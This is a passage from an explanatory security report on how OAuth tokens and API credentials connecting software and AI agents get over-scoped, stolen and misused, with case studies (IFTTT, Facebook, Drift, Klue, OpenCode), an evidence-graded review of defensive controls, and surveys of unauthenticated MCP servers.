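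The supplier also has to store the tokens where its program can use them, so it holds all its customers' tokens together. Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) warned in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* that anyone who breaks into a service linking people's online accounts and household devices can get the tokens of all its users. Even if the shop protects its own systems well, someone who steals its token from any supplier it has connected could reach its customer records.

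### Reckoning a token's reach

A rough way to compare two tokens is to multiply four numbers:

`reach = systems × records per system × permitted operations × remaining hours`

The table applies this to two invented tokens from the shop. One lets a courier's tracking page read the current orders for an hour. The other gives the chat assistant full access to the orders, the customer database and the support desk. It never expires, so its reach is strictly infinite. To give a finite number, the table uses 90 days, on the assumption that someone notices the theft and revokes the token then.

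| Factor | Read-only, one hour | Full access, no expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1 | 3 |
| Records per system | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Permitted operations | 1 (read) | 4 (read, create, change, delete) |
| Remaining hours | 1 | 2,160 |
| Reach | 5,000 | 5,184,000,000 |

The full-access token has about a million times the reach of the narrower one. It lasts 2,160 times as long, which accounts for most of the difference, and it covers 40 times as many records, 4 times as many operations and 3 times as many systems.

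The result is useful for comparison but doesn't measure harm, because it counts reading a name the same as deleting an order. It also overstates the value of a short lifetime when the attacker only wants to copy data. The T-Mobile attacker copied an average of about 37,500 accounts an hour. At that rate, a thief could copy the courier's 5,000 orders in eight minutes, well before the token expired, and all 600,000 records open to the chat assistant in 16 hours. The remaining 89 days of the assistant's token would mainly let the thief collect new records and alter or delete existing ones. To limit copying, the shop therefore has to reduce the number of records a token can reach, since a shorter lifetime mostly limits what the thief can do after copying them.

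A short token lifetime may offer no benefit if the supplier stores a refresh token next to each one-hour access token, because a thief who takes both can keep renewing the access. If the supplier has 1,000 customers like the shop, someone who steals all its stored tokens gets 1,000 times the reach shown in the table.

### Unused access in IFTTT's tokens

In *Decoupled-IFTTT*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017) carefully measured excess scope in IFTTT ("If This Then That"), well before companies connected AI agents to their systems. IFTTT lets people write rules such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven", and it obtains an OAuth token for each service that a user connects. In April 2016 it worked with 297 services.

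The researchers couldn't see IFTTT's own tokens, which pass directly between servers, so they obtained equivalent ones, for example by registering a similar program with a service and requesting the same scope. They then called each function of the service's API twice, once with the valid token and once with a corrupted copy. Many calls failed either way because the test inputs were random, but if the error message changed between the two calls, they could tell whether the valid token had permission. They compared the functions the token could reach with those IFTTT needed for its rules.

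Tests of 941 functions across 24 services showed that 18 of the services had tokens that allowed more than IFTTT needed, with an average of 26 unnecessary functions each. Across all 24, about two thirds of the functions the tokens allowed had no use in any IFTTT rule. The Google Drive token could delete a user's files, although IFTTT had left deletion out of its rules because it was too risky. A thief who took the token could still have deleted files by calling Google Drive directly.

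Users could do little about this. Of the 128 services whose approval pages the researchers recorded, 122 made users accept all the requested access or none of it. Only 21 had fine-grained scopes. For convenience, IFTTT also asked for approval only once per service, so it needed a token broad enough for any rule the user might write later.

These figures are old, and no recent study appears to have repeated the measurement. The 75% is also not an estimate for OAuth tokens in general, because the researchers could only measure services with public APIs, and 16 of the 24 controlled physical devices, which they included because of the higher risk. But the causes they identified, coarse scopes and a single approval for many uses, can occur wherever one company connects its software to another's, not just on IFTTT.

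The team also built a prototype in which each rule had its own token, valid only for one function with fixed inputs. An app on the user's phone held the broader authority and requested the narrow tokens, so the user didn't face an approval page for every rule. The design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule. However, it was hard to adopt because every connected service would have had to support the new tokens. Proposals for agents now face the same difficulty.

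### Facebook's permission to read friends' data

IFTTT's users granted access to their own accounts, but Facebook let its users grant access to other people's data. In April 2010, Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, which let outside developers' apps, such as games, read profile data. A person installing an app saw a screen listing the data it requested. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), if she agreed, Facebook also sent the developer data about her friends, who had not been asked and might never have heard of the app.

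The complaint lists 30 kinds of information that an app could collect about each friend, including birthday, photos, religion and political views, relationships and work history. Friends could opt out, but the setting was on a page about applications, separate from the main privacy settings. People who used no apps had little reason to open that page.

A developer could get this access by ticking a box to accept Facebook's terms. Facebook had a policy that apps should request only the data they needed, but the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Facebook routinely granted broad permissions without checking whether requests followed it. The API was working as designed, and an object-level check would have let these requests through because Facebook's rules allowed an app to read the records of a user's friends with only that user's consent.

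Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would withdraw the permission. New apps lost it immediately, but existing apps kept it until Facebook retired the old version of the API on 30 April 2015. Facebook then gave more than two dozen developers private extensions, a few of which lasted until June 2018.

The one-year grace period helped Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that wanted to predict voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they had liked. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the firm's partner company signed an agreement with the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan in June 2014, five weeks after Facebook's announcement. A new app could not have collected friends' data, but Kogan already had an old one from his university research. He turned it into a personality survey, and a survey company paid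 people a few dollars each to take part.

At first, half of the people invited refused to share their Facebook data. The survey then assured people that it would not download their names or anything else that could identify them, but the app still collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States authorized the app. Through them, Kogan and the firm obtained data on some 50 to 65 million friends, or roughly 200 for each person who consented, including names, birthdates, current cities and likes. If the permission had covered only the people who gave it, the app would have collected at most 270,000 profiles.

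In a later opinion, the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived app users. The firm was bankrupt and filed no answer in time, so, as the law firm Hunton explains, the FTC's rules allowed the agency to accept the alleged facts without a contested hearing.

Withdrawing the permission did not recover data already taken. In December 2015, after press reports, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the firms delete the data. Kogan and the partner company certified that they had done so, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that others still held the data or statistical models based on it. When Facebook investigated its developers more widely in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data they collected had gone, because it had no organised way of tracking it.

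### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, the online database where they keep customer and sales records. In August 2025 an attacker used Drift's tokens to copy those records from one company after another.

The intrusion had begun months earlier. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store program code, and downloaded code from it. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker also searched for and took secrets, such as passwords and keys. The attacker then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other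 systems. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

The attacker could use the tokens to send requests directly to Salesforce. The published account of the theft does not involve Drift's language model.

Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attack lasted from about 8 to 18 August. The attacker first counted a company's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then copied the records in bulk. One published query requested up to 10,000 support cases at once. A chat agent may need to find a visitor's account or open a new case, but it is hard to see why it would need access to thousands of old cases.

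The attacker's main aim seems to have been to find more credentials. They searched the copied data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers may paste a password or key into a message when they ask for help. Each stolen credential could give access to a system that Drift had no connection to, so the number of systems in the reach calculation can grow after the theft.

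Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Each organisation's losses depended partly on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) that the attacker had reached mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic support case data. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were unaffected but that Drift's email connection had exposed one mailbox.

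### How the platforms responded to Drift

On 20 August, two days after the last known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft told customers that only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, but this turned out to be wrong. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled Drift's connection to Workspace, and notified the affected administrators. It advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. As at Optus and GEICO, the first fix covered the connection where people had noticed the problem but left a related one open.

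Salesforce later also disabled its connections with Salesloft's other products as a precaution. It restored them on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek. Until then, salespeople could not import Salesforce records into Salesloft, and their work in Salesloft did not appear in Salesforce. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September. Companies are more hesitant to cut off a supplier on suspicion alone because doing so can interrupt the work that depends on it.

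The type of credential affected how quickly Salesloft could act. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the secrets that identified Drift to other services. But some customers had connected Drift to other software with API keys, and Salesloft could only urge them to revoke each key themselves in that software's settings.

In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues described the weak point of relying on revocation. Short-lived tokens help only if someone detects the break-in promptly and can alert the connected services, perhaps while the attacker still controls the supplier's systems. At Salesloft, the attacker had gained access by March, but nobody revoked the tokens until August.

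Restricting where requests could come from might have stopped the attacker sooner. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. The attacker used others, many of them belonging to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If a customer's Salesforce account had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses, it would have refused the attacker's requests. This protection fails if the attacker can send requests from inside the supplier's systems.

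Salesforce was already tightening its rules on outside apps for a different reason. Before the Drift theft became public, Martin and Chittum (2025) reported that attackers were persuading employees to install a malicious copy of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains that from early September 2025, most users could no longer use an app that their organisation had not installed, though many who had already authorized such an app could continue. The change makes it harder for employees to connect an unknown app, but it does little to stop attackers who steal a trusted app's tokens from its supplier.

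According to Salesforce's *Connected Apps*, the company has restricted the creation of new connected apps since its Spring '26 release, but existing ones keep working. Facebook made a similar exception for existing apps in 2014. Such exceptions are reasonable because a sudden cut-off would break software that people use every day, but they leave in place the access that has built up over the years.

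### Klue and OpenCode in 2026

Ten months after the Drift theft, attackers carried out a similar theft at Klue, a market intelligence company whose software connects to its customers' Salesforce records. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) relays an account from Huntress, a security company that was among the victims. On 11 June 2026, the attackers entered Klue's systems with an old, unused test credential that still worked and added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Klue noticed the next day, and Salesforce disabled the connection on 17 June.

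Credentials can evidently be forgotten, just as APIs can. This credential belonged to Klue, so its customers could not have found it on any list of their own. In *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, Poireault (2026) counts at least five cybersecurity firms among those affected. Huntress told The Hacker News (2026) that it had lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords or data from its security products.

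Microsoft (2026) investigated thefts of this kind and reports that attackers copied Salesforce records in bulk without producing the usual signs of a suspicious sign-in, such as a strange location, an unfamiliar device or a run of wrong passwords. A program that presents a token doesn't sign in the way a person does, so alerts based on employees' logins may not trigger. The requests can still look unusual. An app that normally opens one customer's record at a time would rarely need to count every record in the database and then export them.

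A stored credential can also be worth stealing because it gives access to paid services. OpenCode makes a tool for programming with AI, and its optional hosted service, Console, stores keys for AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Console calls the provider with a team's key, so members can use the models without seeing it. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached one of OpenCode's older systems on 16 October 2026. The company told 1.4% of Console users that their keys might have been exposed. It has not said how many people that is, or confirmed that anyone copied a key.

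Some users said the problem had already cost them money. One reported $281 in charges on his OpenAI key and $168 on his Anthropic key for usage that wasn't his, and another put his losses at $1,700. These reports come from the users themselves, and the charges could have another cause.

Deleting a stolen key from Console does not stop a thief from using it, because the provider will accept any copy until the owner revokes the key with the provider. A spending budget set in Console doesn't stop the thief either, since it counts only requests that pass through Console, and the thief can send requests directly to the provider. A spending limit set with the provider would cover requests sent either way. Giving each tool its own key makes misuse easier to trace and lets the owner revoke one key without interrupting the other tools.

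## Which API security controls have proved effective?

It is much harder to show that a control prevents breaches in general than to look back at one breach and name a control that would have stopped it. This is partly because companies rarely publish anything about attacks that failed.

The most useful evidence comes from a large platform that changes a rule for everyone and has counts from before and after the change. If leaks of one type of key fall once the platform starts blocking them, while leaks of types it doesn't block continue, the blocking probably caused the drop. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of attack by showing mathematically that a protocol, the agreed sequence of messages between programs, resists every attack by an adversary with stated powers, but it applies only to software that follows the protocol. An account of a breach can show that a control would have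 stopped one attack, but not what the attacker would have tried next. For example, after TracFone blocked its attackers' first method, they switched to another.

Guidance, such as OWASP's advice to use random record numbers, is expert opinion. It may well be right, but it isn't evidence that a control works.

### Authentication by default

In many APIs, developers add authentication to each endpoint that needs it, so an endpoint they forget is open to anyone. With authentication by default, the server refuses every request without a valid credential unless a developer has marked the endpoint as public. A forgotten endpoint is then closed, and if the company meant it to be public, the first visitor gets an error, which exposes the mistake.

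This control guards against failures like the one at the Authy endpoint, but a later code change can weaken the default, as ACMA alleges happened at Optus. The online shop would therefore also need an automatic test that, at each release, sends a request without a credential to every address and raises an alarm if the server returns data.

There are better numbers for multi-factor authentication (MFA), a related control that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that used Microsoft's sign-in service between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity. From that sample, the researchers estimated that attackers had compromised 0.0079% of all accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those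 without, a reduction of 99.2%.

The researchers all worked at Microsoft, which sells the service. Organisations that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways, so MFA may not account for the whole difference. The study also didn't follow companies that made MFA compulsory after a breach, so it didn't measure the effect of that requirement.

Another result from the same study avoids most of these problems. It covers 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers tried to sign in with the correct password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed in about 1%. MFA might well have kept out the attackers who used stolen passwords to enter Travelers' portal for insurance agents. However, an earlier Google study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found that sign-in challenges stopped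 all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

These figures apply to people signing in. The shop's warehouse software can't read a code from a phone, and the thief who took Drift's tokens never had to sign in to Salesforce. MFA on employees' accounts can make tokens harder to steal, but it doesn't limit what a thief can do with a stolen one.

### Object-level checks in shared code

Developers can route every request for an order through a single piece of code instead of writing an object-level check for every endpoint. In the shop, this could be a function that requires both an order number and a caller and, when Maria is the caller, always adds "and customer = Maria" to the database query. Some databases can apply such a rule themselves, so even a query for all orders returns only Maria's.

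The shared code also makes testing easier. A shop with four kinds of user and 300 endpoints needs at least 1,200 tests to cover every endpoint separately. If those endpoints handle only 20 types of record, 80 tests cover the shared rules, though the shop must also confirm that every endpoint uses them.

The First American document leak and the DJI vacuum incident show the harm a missing authorization check can do. If First American's document store had checked each reader's right to a document, the 2014 update to its web application could not have exposed the documents to strangers so easily. But this is an inference from one case, and it doesn't show how many leaks companies avoid by moving their checks into shared code.

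A mistake in a shared rule affects every endpoint that uses it. Code that reads the database directly, such as a nightly report or an export function, may bypass the rule. The check also depends on knowing who the real caller is, and a key shared by a whole department hides that.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

The best evidence that narrow scopes and early expiry matter comes from credentials that companies have published by accident.

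Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined the home pages of about 10 million websites for *Keys on Doormats*, including all the files a browser downloads to display them. They found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, among them Amazon's cloud, the payment company Stripe and OpenAI. One credential belonged to a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. A token that expired after an hour would have been unusable for almost all of that time.

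The researchers also found that the 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token opened 3,496 repositories while others opened none, so narrowing a few very broad tokens would have removed much of the exposure. Owners may not know which tokens are that broad. A developer whose software runs radio transmitters in drones and toys told the researchers that an exposed token could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access.

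Companies often leave exposed credentials working even after someone has found them. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested secrets that had leaked into public code and still worked in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says this is because a company may have copied a key into many systems and can't replace it without breaking something. An expiry date helps because it disables a credential without anyone deciding to act. It also forces the company to build a routine way of replacing credentials.

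None of this evidence comes from a trial comparing companies that shortened token lifetimes with companies that didn't. A short lifetime also doesn't stop an attacker from quickly copying data or stealing a refresh token.

### Secret scanning and push protection

Secret scanning searches code for strings that look like credentials. Push protection runs this scan when a developer uploads ("pushes") code to GitHub and blocks the upload if it finds one, so the credential never becomes public. GitHub's scanning covers more than 200 types of token and pattern from over 180 service providers, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024).

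GitHub turned on push protection by default for public repositories in early 2024. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) found that leaks of OpenAI keys and GitHub App keys fell sharply after the change, while leaks of MySQL and MongoDB database passwords showed no comparable fall. A general change in developers' habits is unlikely to explain the fall, since all these leaks occurred on the same platform over the same period. The finding of a fall is more credible because GitGuardian sells a rival scanner and has a reason to stress the gaps in GitHub's.

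The credentials differ mainly in format. OpenAI's keys begin with "sk-", while a database password can be any string. A scanner that blocks uploads has to be right most of the time, or developers will learn to ignore it. Demir and colleagues found that 85% of the strings their software flagged as credentials for the messaging service Telegram, which have a distinctive format, worked. For GitHub tokens, a loose pattern that also matched ordinary web identifiers produced 1.9 million candidates, of which only 119 worked. But a recognisable format isn't always enough. Leaks of Google API keys, which have a standard prefix, rose towards the end of 2024.

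GitHub reported in 2025 that push protection was blocking several secrets a minute and had blocked millions since it became the default. The number of leaks prevented may be lower, because some blocked strings may have been harmless and developers can override a block with a few clicks.

Meanwhile, the total number of leaks has kept growing. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code in 2025 and called this a 34% increase. Its previous report counted 23.8 million, which would make the increase about 20%, so it presumably revised the older count. The total rose because developers published much more code. The number of secrets per repository stayed about the same, which GitGuardian credits partly to push protection.

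Scanning stored code also misses keys that enter a website when it is built. Suppose a developer at the shop keeps a payment key out of the code and saves it in the build server's settings. If those settings are wrong, the build program copies the key into a file that every visitor's browser downloads. A scan of the repository won't find the key, because it was never there. In JavaScript, the language of most code that runs in browsers, 62% of the exposures Demir and colleagues found were in files produced by such build programs. Companies therefore need to scan the finished website as well as the code.

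### Open banking and the Financial-grade API

A stolen token is much less useful if the server also requires something the thief doesn't have. Banks use this idea in the Financial-grade API (FAPI), a strict set of rules for using OAuth written by the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. FAPI lets a budgeting app read a customer's bank account or start a payment. Under its rules for payments, the token works only with a cryptographic key that the app holds.

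Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters (2019), in *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*, built a mathematical model of browsers, apps, banks and an attacker who controls the network. FAPI is meant to withstand token leaks, so their model let tokens reach the attacker. One property they tried to prove was that an attacker could never reach an honest customer's account. Their first attempts at a proof failed and exposed four previously unknown attacks.

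One of these attacks works even if the attacker doesn't have the app's key. Suppose an attacker has stolen Maria's token for the budgeting app and controls one of the banks that the app supports. The attacker opens the app and connects it to this dishonest bank, which supplies Maria's stolen token as if it were newly issued. If the app's settings direct it to fetch the data from Maria's real bank, for instance because someone tricked the app's company into entering the wrong address, the app sends that bank her token along with its own key. Both are correct, so the bank returns Maria's data, and the app displays it to the attacker.

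To prevent this, the researchers proposed that the app also identify the bank that supplied the token, so that Maria's bank can refuse a token that came through another bank. They proved that, with this and other fixes, the protocol had the security properties they wanted, except that an attacker could still get a customer logged in to an app under the attacker's identity. They proved that one type of app was safe from this attack, but found no fix for the others that didn't require major changes to the standard.

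The proof doesn't show whether short token lifetimes help, because tokens in its model never expire. The protection therefore holds even if a stolen token lasts forever. But the model also assumes that the bank's server applies its own rules correctly, and a real bank could follow FAPI exactly and still forget the object-level check on one endpoint.

For the next version, the researchers worked alongside the people writing the standard. Their 2022 analysis, partly funded by the Australian government, proved the security properties of the main profile, according to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0*. The foundation's final text (2025) excludes apps that can't keep a secret, including many that run entirely on a customer's device, because the people who wrote it knew of no way to protect them equally well. *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*, by Hosseyni, Küsters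 and Würtele, lists Norway's health login service and Australia's rules for sharing consumer data among the early adopters.

In mid-2024 the same team found another flaw while analysing a different specification. An app can prove its identity to a bank by signing a statement that names the intended recipient, but the rules for naming the recipient were loose. A dishonest bank could get an app to sign a statement that an honest bank would accept, then use it to pose as the app. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-04* (2025), from the group that maintains OAuth, record the proposed fix of naming each bank only by its official identifier. They list FAPI 2 among the specifications that already used this rule. Jones's *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the flaw affected numerous other specifications. The IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security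 BCP* (2026) adds the attack to the general security advice for OAuth, but it was still a draft in July 2026.

The FAPI proofs are strong evidence that the protocol's design is secure. They don't measure how much fraud the protocol has prevented, and banks still have to implement it correctly.

### Inventory and retirement

An inventory helps a company find the APIs it should repair or switch off. Switching an API off is safer than repairing it, because an API that no longer runs can't leak data. This would have been enough to prevent the Optus breach. Facebook achieved something similar by withdrawing apps' permission to read friends' data, but only once the extensions had ended.

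GitHub's clean-up of secrets in its internal repositories was harder partly because some repositories had no clear owner. GitHub scanned more than 15,000 repositories and got over 20,000 alerts about possible secrets. About 18,000 came from five repositories and were inactive, many of them fake keys for testing the scanner. More than 2,000 others needed attention. The clean-up took nine months, and the security team could find a working key without knowing who could replace it. GitHub then started a separate project to give every repository an owner.

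This is one company's account, and it concerns keys in code, not live APIs. It supports the idea that ownership speeds up repairs but doesn't show that companies with inventories have fewer breaches. Inventories also go out of date.

Before retiring version 1 of its orders API, the shop could switch it off for an hour and see who complains. It should keep the logs afterwards. GitHub generally avoided deleting unused repositories during its clean-up, because deletion would have destroyed the history that investigators would need if a leak were discovered later.

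### Fewer fields

The server can build each response from a list of permitted fields, so an attacker who gets past the other checks gets less data. If a developer later adds a fraud score to the database, the server won't return it until someone adds it to the list.

GEICO's experience offers some evidence that returning fewer fields works. After the company masked licence numbers on its website, the attackers moved to the insurance agents' tool, which suggests that the website was no longer useful to them. Their move also shows that the control protects only the endpoints where a company applies it. Returning fewer fields also doesn't help when the answer itself is sensitive, as it was at the Authy endpoint.

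### Rate limits

A rate limit slows down a caller who is copying records. How much it helps depends on what it counts. Suppose that a thief wants 500,000 of the shop's orders:

| Request rate | Records per request | Time to copy 500,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a second | 1 | 83 minutes |
| 60 a minute | 1 | 5.8 days |
| 60 a minute | 100 | 83 minutes |

Lowering the limit from 100 requests a second to 60 a minute makes the theft take 100 times as long. But if another endpoint returns 100 orders per request, the thief can use it to finish in 83 minutes again. The limit therefore has to count the records returned across all endpoints.

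Even a limit on records only buys time, and the time is useful only if someone notices:

`records lost = records per minute × minutes until someone stops the theft`

The T-Mobile attacker had access for about 41 days. A limit of 60 accounts a minute across all of the attacker's requests would have reduced the loss from 37 million accounts to about 3.5 million, which is still a very large breach. To keep the loss below 10,000 accounts at that rate, T-Mobile would have had to stop the attacker in under three hours.

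The company also has to decide which requests count toward the same limit. If the limit is 60 records a minute per internet address, the thief could use 20,000 addresses to copy all 500,000 orders in 25 seconds. Counting by customer account is better, but the thief may be able to open many accounts. A cap on the endpoint's total output would apply across all accounts, but the thief could then use up the allowance and lock out real customers.

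A limit on attempts can prevent attackers from guessing a short-lived code. If the shop cancels a six-digit password reset code after five wrong attempts, an attacker has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it.

### Unpredictable record numbers

If order identifiers are long and random, almost none of a thief's guesses will match a real order. A random 128-bit identifier has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If 500,000 of them belong to orders, a thief making 100 guesses a second would need about 2 × 10²³ years, on average, to find one.

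Random document numbers would have made it impractical to find First American's documents by counting through them, but would not have protected documents that Google had already indexed or whose links someone had forwarded. Some identifiers, such as the phone numbers in the Authy case, can't be random. A company that changes its numbering may also leave existing records with their old numbers.

### Logging and alerts

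A useful log records who requested which record and when. Stealing data through a missing authorization check produces no errors, so an alert can count how many different customers' records one caller has opened. A shopper normally opens only her own records, so an account that reads 50 people's orders in an hour deserves attention even if it stays within its rate limit.

The delays at T-Mobile and GEICO and the missing logs at First American show why detection matters, but they don't show how often a good alert would have detected the attacker.

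The effect of an alert is easier to measure. Demir and colleagues emailed the organisations whose exposed credentials they had found, then checked the websites daily for two weeks. The number of exposed credentials fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. Without any warning, only about 10% had disappeared in the first month. The study had no unwarned control group, but the difference is large enough that the emails probably caused most of it.

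Many organisations removed the credential from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it. As a result, the number of credentials that still worked fell by only 26%. About six months after the emails, 660 of the original 1,175 still worked. The number visible on websites had risen again to 1,019, which the researchers attribute to organisations accidentally republishing them. In addition, 58% of the warning emails bounced. Alerts need to reach someone who can revoke the credential and knows that deleting it from the page isn't enough.

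### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "strong" means a measurement or proof directly supports the control, and "moderate" means measurements support it indirectly. "Weak" means only individual incidents and reasoning support it, with no measured reduction in breaches. A weak grade is not a reason to leave out a control, least of all the object-level check.

| Control | Evidence | Basis for the grade | Main way it fails |
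|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication by default | Weak | Authy, First American and Optus | A later change weakens it |
| MFA for people | Strong | Meyer and colleagues' account data | Doesn't protect stolen tokens |
| Object-level checks in shared code | Weak | First American and DJI | Other code bypasses the check |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Moderate | Reach and lifetime of exposed keys | Thief copies data quickly or renews the token |
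| Tokens that need the app's key (FAPI) | Strong for the protocol | Formal proofs | Faulty implementation, or an attack outside the model |
| Push protection | Strong for some key formats | Leaks before and after GitHub's new default | Ordinary passwords, overrides and keys added later |
| Inventory and retirement | Weak | Optus and GitHub's clean-up | The list is incomplete or out of date |
| Fewer fields | Weak | GEICO | Another endpoint returns the full record |
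| Rate limits | Weak | Arithmetic and T-Mobile | Limit counts requests, or nobody notices the theft |
| Unpredictable record numbers | Weak | Arithmetic and First American | The identifiers leak |
| Logging and alerts | Moderate | Demir and colleagues' warnings to organisations | Nobody recognises the theft or revokes the key |

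## Do the same failures recur when agents are connected?

Missing authentication has clearly recurred. Researchers have found thousands of MCP servers on the internet that let anyone connect without a credential, and at least one exposed a company's customer records. Missing object-level checks, over-permissive access and forgotten systems have also turned up in companies' AI products, but only in individual cases, and there are no good counts of how common they are.

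Most of the numbers concern MCP servers because researchers can find those from outside. If a company uses its own private code to connect an agent to an internal API, no internet scan will detect the connection.

### Thousands of open servers

Zhou and colleagues made the largest count of live MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 responded as an MCP server should. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

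Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) relied on API keys or other fixed secrets, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without any apparent sensitive data, so the 40% figure is not the share of companies with MCP servers that are exposing their data. But one server was connected to a company's customer database. The company had intended the server for internal use and had mistakenly left out authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, which is now listed as CVE-2025-61510. They don't give the size of their selection, so readers can't estimate how many of the other open servers hold real data.

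The study also counted addresses rather than companies. About a third of the 1,118 OAuth servers the team examined more closely were duplicates, such as several copies of one service. If open servers are duplicated at a different rate, the 40.55% figure is inaccurate.

The team also tested 119 OAuth servers from start to finish and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common involved dynamic client registration, an OAuth feature that lets an unknown program register itself with a service automatically. On 114 servers, such a program could have the code that completes a login sent to any address, so an attacker could collect the code of a user who clicked a link and approved the request. This takes more work than calling an open server because the attacker has to trick someone first. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over real accounts.

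The 119 servers were not a random sample either. The team tested only servers that offer dynamic client registration, because the others needed manual work, so registration flaws unsurprisingly top the list. The team also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict enterprise access controls, more than twice as many as it tested. Their owners probably take more care than most, but the team couldn't test whether those servers check requests properly once a caller has access.

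### Why another audit found 92%

Padilla (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Exposed by Design*. Padilla, an independent researcher, collected candidate servers in July 2026 from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, MCP directories and public records of website certificates, and confirmed 640. Padilla ran active security tests on 414 of them, and 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Padilla at one point calls the 380 servers unauthenticated, but "no OAuth" includes servers that require an API key or another fixed secret. Under the "no OAuth" definition, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70%.

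The way Padilla selected servers probably explains much of the rest. The software confirmed only servers that completed the opening exchange of messages, and it excluded those that responded with an authentication error. OAuth servers often refuse callers without a token during that exchange, so the audit left out many servers that a fair count would have included.

Padilla also found that on 21 July, anyone could use the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) without a credential, a lower share than Zhou and colleagues found. The two tests may differ, since a server can respond to an opening message from anyone and still require a credential to call a tool. Padilla also states that all testing was on servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the 23%. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for MCP servers in general.

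A different sample can reverse the result. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took 179 server addresses from the official MCP registry and from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers. Only 76 were reachable. Smithery hosted 56 of them, of which 53 required a login and three failed to connect. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login, seven were open and three failed.

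| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No authentication | 40.55% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same servers | No OAuth | About 70% |
| Padilla | 414 servers that accepted testing | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla | 464 servers confirmed on 21 July | Tools usable without a credential | 23% |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers | Tool list open to anyone | 9% |
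| Sohail | The 20 not hosted by Smithery | Tool list open to anyone | 35% |

Smithery puts a login in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to write authentication themselves. This is some evidence for authentication by default, though Sohail points out that developers who choose Smithery may also be more careful to begin with. Developers on Smithery still have to write the object-level checks.

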